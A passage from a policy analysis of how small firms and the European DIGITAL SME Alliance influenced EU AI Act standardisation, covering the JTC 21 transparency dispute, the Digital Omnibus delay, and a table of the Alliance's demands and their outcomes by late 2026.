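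The Commission also points to its funding for the Annex III organisations. SBS receives the most. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, the environmental organisation ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. The Commission found in a 2025 evaluation that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs. The Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both could be right, because a grant can cover an organisation's current costs and still be far too small for it to match the staff of a large company.

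Corporate Europe Observatory took its criticism to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and further improve the balance of interests. It proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

The Commission replied that it had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each person. The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the public's right to see EU law doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It said publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests because the two bodies' members sell the finished standards.

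In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, said this reply left important questions open. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but it hadn't decided whether the same might apply to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies.

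Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives the main reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) put this request in its headline.

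The decision is about the Commission's conduct. It doesn't address whether large firms dominate JTC 21, so it doesn't clear them of that. If CEN and CENELEC published the experts' affiliations, anyone could repeat the Observatory's count properly and sort the companies by size.

### Do small firms and civil society want the same thing?

Small firms and civil society groups both complain that standards work is slow and expensive, and that discussions that start at ISO and IEC are hard to follow. One non-profit participant told the Observatory that just getting the documents took nine months. These shared complaints gave SBS and ETUC good reason to set up the task group on inclusiveness together.

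Small firms and trade unions can want different things once both are helping to draft a standard. Suppose a draft required a small recruitment software firm to check its rankings for bias against women, older applicants and disabled applicants, with enough data on each group to detect small differences. A trade union would probably support this. The firm might have very few records from disabled applicants, and might ask for a simpler check on the data it already has. That check would be cheaper, but it could miss discrimination.

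In a dispute like this, the small firm might be on the same side as a large company that wants lighter requirements. The Observatory treats light standards as a victory for large technology companies, but such standards can save small firms money too. The exception is a standard that is light because it is vague, since a large company can pay lawyers to interpret it, whereas a small firm would usually do better with a precise requirement that it can afford to meet.

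The two sides may also disagree about who should decide. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that EU legislators write more of the substance into the law and leave the standards bodies less discretion. Clearer laws could reduce a small firm's need for legal advice, but they would also leave its experts less to negotiate in the committee, where the Alliance and SBS have worked to get them a place.

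The Observatory's proposal to copy the rules for expert groups would conflict more directly with small firms' interests. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The European Commission pointed out that such a rule would keep companies that provide AI systems out of JTC 21. It would exclude Microsoft and also a twelve-person firm, which has just as direct an interest in the standard's requirements for its only product. Small firms could support publishing everyone's affiliation without accepting that rule.

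## What did the Alliance ask for, and what did it get?

The Alliance got most of the extra time it wanted, some relief on costs, and little change in how JTC 21 works. It's hard to show that the Alliance caused any of these changes, because SBS and other business groups were asking for much the same things.

### The 2021 position paper and the 2022 open letter

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and that September the Alliance published a position paper on it, which its *European AI Act* summarises. The Alliance objected that the proposal left a great deal to standards bodies, where larger companies dominate and SMEs have few representatives. It also said that many standards don't suit small companies, which lose product development time working out how to apply them. It wanted adequate SME representation in standards bodies, and either low compliance costs or financial help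 with them.

The Alliance also wrote that every high-risk product would need an assessment by a public body, which overstated the burden. Among the stand-alone uses that the final Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems ever need an outside assessor. The twelve-person recruitment software firm can assess its own product, so its main burden is the work of following the standards or complying with the Act without them.

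Small Business Standards (SBS) had sent the Commission its own paper, *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021), a few weeks earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a press release about the paper, SBS also asked for small firms to take an active part in writing standards and warned against a "one-size-fits-all" approach. Its demand that firms get the standards they need for compliance free of charge doesn't appear in the Alliance's summary.

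In October 2022, the Alliance presented an open letter to the members of the European Parliament working on the Act. Sixty companies and business associations signed it, according to the Alliance's *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*. They asked for sandboxes, standards and fines suited to small firms. On its AI page, the Alliance sums up the part on standards as "inclusive standards-setting" and adds that it submitted amendments on "participative standardisation". The closest match in the final Act is Article 40, which calls for a balanced representation of interests. The Alliance doesn't say whether Parliament adopted any of its wording, and trade unions and consumer groups also had reasons to want that clause.

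### The response to the draft standardisation request

The Alliance made its most detailed demands on standards in its response to the draft of the Commission's first standardisation request. It published two undated versions of this response. The longer one cites a planning document for 2022, so both are probably from that year.

The shorter version, *AI Standardisation Requests*, is entirely in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's name. The Alliance wanted the standards bodies to consider what conformity assessment would cost SMEs, and to avoid tests that are prohibitively expensive by default, such as those that need large datasets. It also proposed that the bodies report on these costs and on SME participation, and consult SBS's Digitalisation Working Group and the Alliance's Focus Group AI on drafts.

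In the longer version, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance repeats the passage on costs almost word for word, but in SBS's name. Both organisations therefore make the demand, and it is unclear from the texts which of them wrote it first. The longer version also includes three points that the shorter one lacks.

One of the Alliance's requests was to reuse existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 25012, a general model of data quality. It argued that any requirements specific to AI should build on such work, and that record keeping needed no AI-specific requirements at all. This would help firms that already follow the older standards. But an existing standard may not address the risks that the Act is about, as the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 showed. JTC 21 has gone on to draft separate AI standards on datasets and on logging. They may borrow from older texts, but a separate AI standard for logging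 goes against the Alliance's request on record keeping.

The Alliance also wanted logs, the automatic records of what a system does, to be available for as long as an affected person might need them to defend their rights. It asked for this even though it listed record keeping among the things that can hold small firms back. Keeping logs that long would help a rejected job applicant, but it would add to the recruitment firm's storage costs.

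The last request is for the inclusiveness fund, which would pay for SMEs and other under-represented groups to join technical committees. An ad hoc group at CEN and CENELEC had already proposed it, and the Alliance called it "a step in the right direction". The nearest equivalents today are the EU's grants to SBS and the StandICT.eu grants for individual experts, neither of which is reserved for work on AI.

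The Commission's final requests met some of these demands. They require reporting on SME participation, though the Commission could have taken this duty from the 2012 Regulation. The 2025 request's sentence on SMEs' "specificities and costs" matches the demands more closely, because it refers specifically to conformity assessment, the Alliance's main worry. This is probably the best sign that the Alliance and SBS influenced the requests, but the only evidence for it is the similar wording.

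The idea of consulting the Focus Group AI on drafts ran into CEN and CENELEC's confidentiality rules.

### The October 2025 campaign for a delay

By autumn 2025, the high-risk obligations were ten months away and the Alliance had turned to the timetable. Its report of 22 October found that most of the standards were still drafts, according to MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025).

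In the op-ed *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, the Alliance's secretary general, Toffaletti (2025), wrote that CEN and CENELEC had published 15 of 45 standards and that the Commission had cited none. Nearly half would still be missing in August 2026, even on optimistic projections. Only eight of the 27 member states had clearly designated the authorities that would supervise the market. Only Spain had a sandbox ready, and it hadn't been fully tested.

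Toffaletti proposed that the obligations should start for SMEs no earlier than six months after all the relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were in operation. The Alliance went further in *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter to the Commission's president. It asked for a delay until at least August 2027 for companies of every size, along with the same six-month rule.

Six months is a modest request, since *Making digital regulation work*, an article about interviews with 23 AI providers, gives 6 to 12 months as a realistic period for implementing a single standard. But the rule had no final date, so one late standard could have delayed the law indefinitely. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees already suspected large companies of stalling the committee, and this rule would have given any company that disliked the Act a strong reason to stall it.

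### What do the 45 standards include?

In the joint letter, the Alliance describes the 45 standards as "mandated by the AI Act". This is wrong, because the Act doesn't require any particular number and the Commission's request covers ten subjects. Toffaletti's phrase "foreseen for publication" is more accurate. The 45 appear to be everything on JTC 21's work programme at the time.

By July 2026, the programme had grown to 53 documents, 18 published and 35 in development, according to ILNAS. They include a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists and a draft taxonomy of computer vision tasks. The recruitment software firm needs none of these to comply with the Act. Judging by their titles, only about ten of the documents ILNAS names cover subjects in the Commission's request.

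The Alliance's case would have been stronger if it had counted only those ten or so standards, because the 15 documents published by October 2025 included none of them. Providers were still waiting for the first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286, which came out only in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, about a month after the Alliance's report. That is very little time to draft a law, so the October campaign is very unlikely to have prompted it. The Alliance may have had some influence earlier, when the Commission ran a public consultation, a call for evidence and a "reality check" with stakeholders, and asked a panel of SMEs what they needed.

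The proposal linked the new start date to the standards, which was close to what the Alliance wanted. SMEunited, a European association of small business organisations, praised the Commission for a delay "until standards and guidance are ready" (EUbusiness, *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness*, 2025).

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), doesn't have this link. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The obligations now start on fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for the delay. They also wrote that the Commission should have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but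 the obligations will start even if it doesn't.

For the recruitment firm, the new date is sixteen months later than the old one and four months later than the Alliance's minimum. It may still fail the six-month test:

- **Standards:** The Commission would have to cite all the relevant ones by 2 June 2027. At the pace of EN 18286, any draft that entered its public enquiry after mid-June 2026 would miss that date.
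- **Sandboxes:** Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open them, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. If a country uses all of that time, its firms will have four months to test their systems.
- **Guidance:** The Commission's guidance on monitoring a system after its sale is due by 2 September 2027, which leaves three months.

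Providers of AI in regulated products have until August 2028, so they are much more likely to get their six months.

The rules also exempt systems already on the market. If the recruitment firm lawfully starts selling its software before 2 December 2027, the high-risk obligations apply only once it significantly changes the design. If it sells to a public authority, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A small company that constantly updates its software may soon lose the exemption.

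### What the Omnibus changed for small firms

The most useful change for small firms concerns quality management. The original Act let microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. The Omnibus extends this option to all SMEs that have no partner or linked enterprises. The twelve-person firm was too big before but now qualifies, as long as no other company holds a large stake in it. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts a firm can simplify, but the law sets no deadline. The law also contains no guidance on how a firm that takes this route should use EN 18286.

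SMEs can also submit simplified technical documentation on a form that the Commission must provide and outside assessors must accept. The Omnibus opens this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME definition. These companies also gain from several other provisions, including a lower cap on fines. This helps growing firms, but it means small firms share some of their concessions with larger competitors.

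Another new clause requires the Commission to request standards that let a company comply with the AI Act and the rules for its particular product together. The lawmakers expected this to avoid duplicate testing and cut costs, above all for SMEs. The Alliance had made a similar argument against duplication in its response to the draft request, though about existing standards for data and records.

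The Alliance welcomed the proposal on the day it came out. Its statement, *Digital Omnibus*, called the changes "small but meaningful steps" and listed the delay first. Most of the statement was about Europe's dependence on foreign technology and the case for favouring European suppliers in public procurement.

Some of what the Alliance praised changed before adoption. It welcomed a plan to move the duty to make staff competent in AI from companies to the Commission. Under the final law, companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Alliance also welcomed an EU-level sandbox, which the Commission's AI Office may now set up but doesn't have to. If it does, SMEs and small mid-caps will get priority access.

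### Who else wanted a delay, and who opposed it?

The Alliance was one of several groups calling for more time. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a position paper on behalf of European AI companies, warned in the same month that the standards were unlikely to be ready. Toffaletti also cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a report on the EU's competitiveness, as saying that enforcement shouldn't outpace readiness. Because so many others made the same argument, the Alliance's share of the credit can't be measured.

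Human rights and consumer groups opposed the Omnibus, arguing in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* that it went far beyond the "technical changes" the Commission was supposed to make and that the Commission hadn't followed basic democratic procedures. The delay also means that an applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 won't have the protection the high-risk rules would have given them. If the software stays the same, later applicants may not have it either.

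On the other hand, rules that firms don't know how to follow may not protect applicants well. That seems a good reason to wait for the standards, but a weaker reason to exempt products already on sale.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the law from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time without fixing this. Whether that is true for small firms depends a lot on the guidelines for simplified quality management. If they are vague, the recruitment firm will face nearly the same work in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

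### Where the standards stand in late 2026

EN 18286 is still the only requested standard that gives a presumption of conformity. Its citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk management draft has been in public enquiry, and the cybersecurity draft has probably reached the same stage, since iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows a Slovenian edition dated 1 July. None of SBS's 2025 digital experts followed the cybersecurity working group, so small firms may have had little say in that draft.

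In July 2026, ILNAS listed the standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and conformity assessment as still in development. JTC 21 is also preparing two technical reports that could help a small firm. One is a checklist for managing AI risks, and the other is an overview of how the standards relate to each other.

There is little public evidence that EN 18286 contains anything written for small firms. CEN and CENELEC don't mention small firms when they describe the standard's benefits. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC says that its experts contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements. SBS was at least as well placed as ANEC to influence the standard, since one of its experts was the convenor, but neither SBS nor the Alliance names a clause that it proposed.

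### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

The Commission's proposal to replace the 2012 Regulation could affect who pays for small firms' experts. In October 2026, SBS, SMEunited and EBC, which represents small construction firms, objected to parts of it in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). As they read it, the proposal seems to limit the official SME representative's role to standards that the Commission has requested in support of EU law. They want EU funding to keep covering both the representative organisations and SME experts' work on European and international standards.

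The limit probably wouldn't affect the main AI standards, because the Commission requested them. The risk is to SME participation at ISO and IEC, where many of JTC 21's texts start. Their joint AI committee had 48 standards in development in July 2026, and the EU might no longer pay for SME experts to follow that work.

The proposal would also make cited standards free, which SBS had asked for in 2021. The three organisations now warn that the cost mustn't come out of support for SME experts. They also worry that the Commission could rely too much on its own common specifications and on newly designated standards developers. But the proposal broadly keeps the existing rules on inclusiveness, which they welcomed, and SMEunited's president said that citing technical specifications could give SMEs legal certainty sooner.

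The Alliance didn't sign the statement, though as a founding member of SBS it may well agree.

### Demands and outcomes

| Demand | Outcome by late 2026 | Evidence that the Alliance contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Better SME representation in standards bodies (2021, 2022) | Duties to encourage and report on participation; no reserved seats or votes | Weak: the 2012 Regulation already had similar duties |
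| Standards that take account of SMEs' conformity costs (about 2022, with SBS) | The 2025 request asks for "appropriate consideration" of these costs | Moderate: similar wording, but no document credits the Alliance |
| Reuse of existing standards (about 2022) | Partial at best; separate AI standards on datasets and logging are in development | None |
| An inclusiveness fund (about 2022) | No fund reserved for AI; general grants continue | None: a CEN and CENELEC group proposed the fund |
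| Consultation of the Focus Group AI on drafts (about 2022) | Drafts stay confidential until the public enquiry | None |
| No high-risk obligations until August 2027 at the earliest (2025) | Met: December 2027 or August 2028 | Weak: a public campaign, but many others asked too |
| Six months between the last supporting tool and the obligations (2025) | Not guaranteed: the dates are fixed | None in the final law |
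| Lower compliance costs (2021) | Simplified quality management for most SMEs | Weak: the Commission also consulted SMEs directly |
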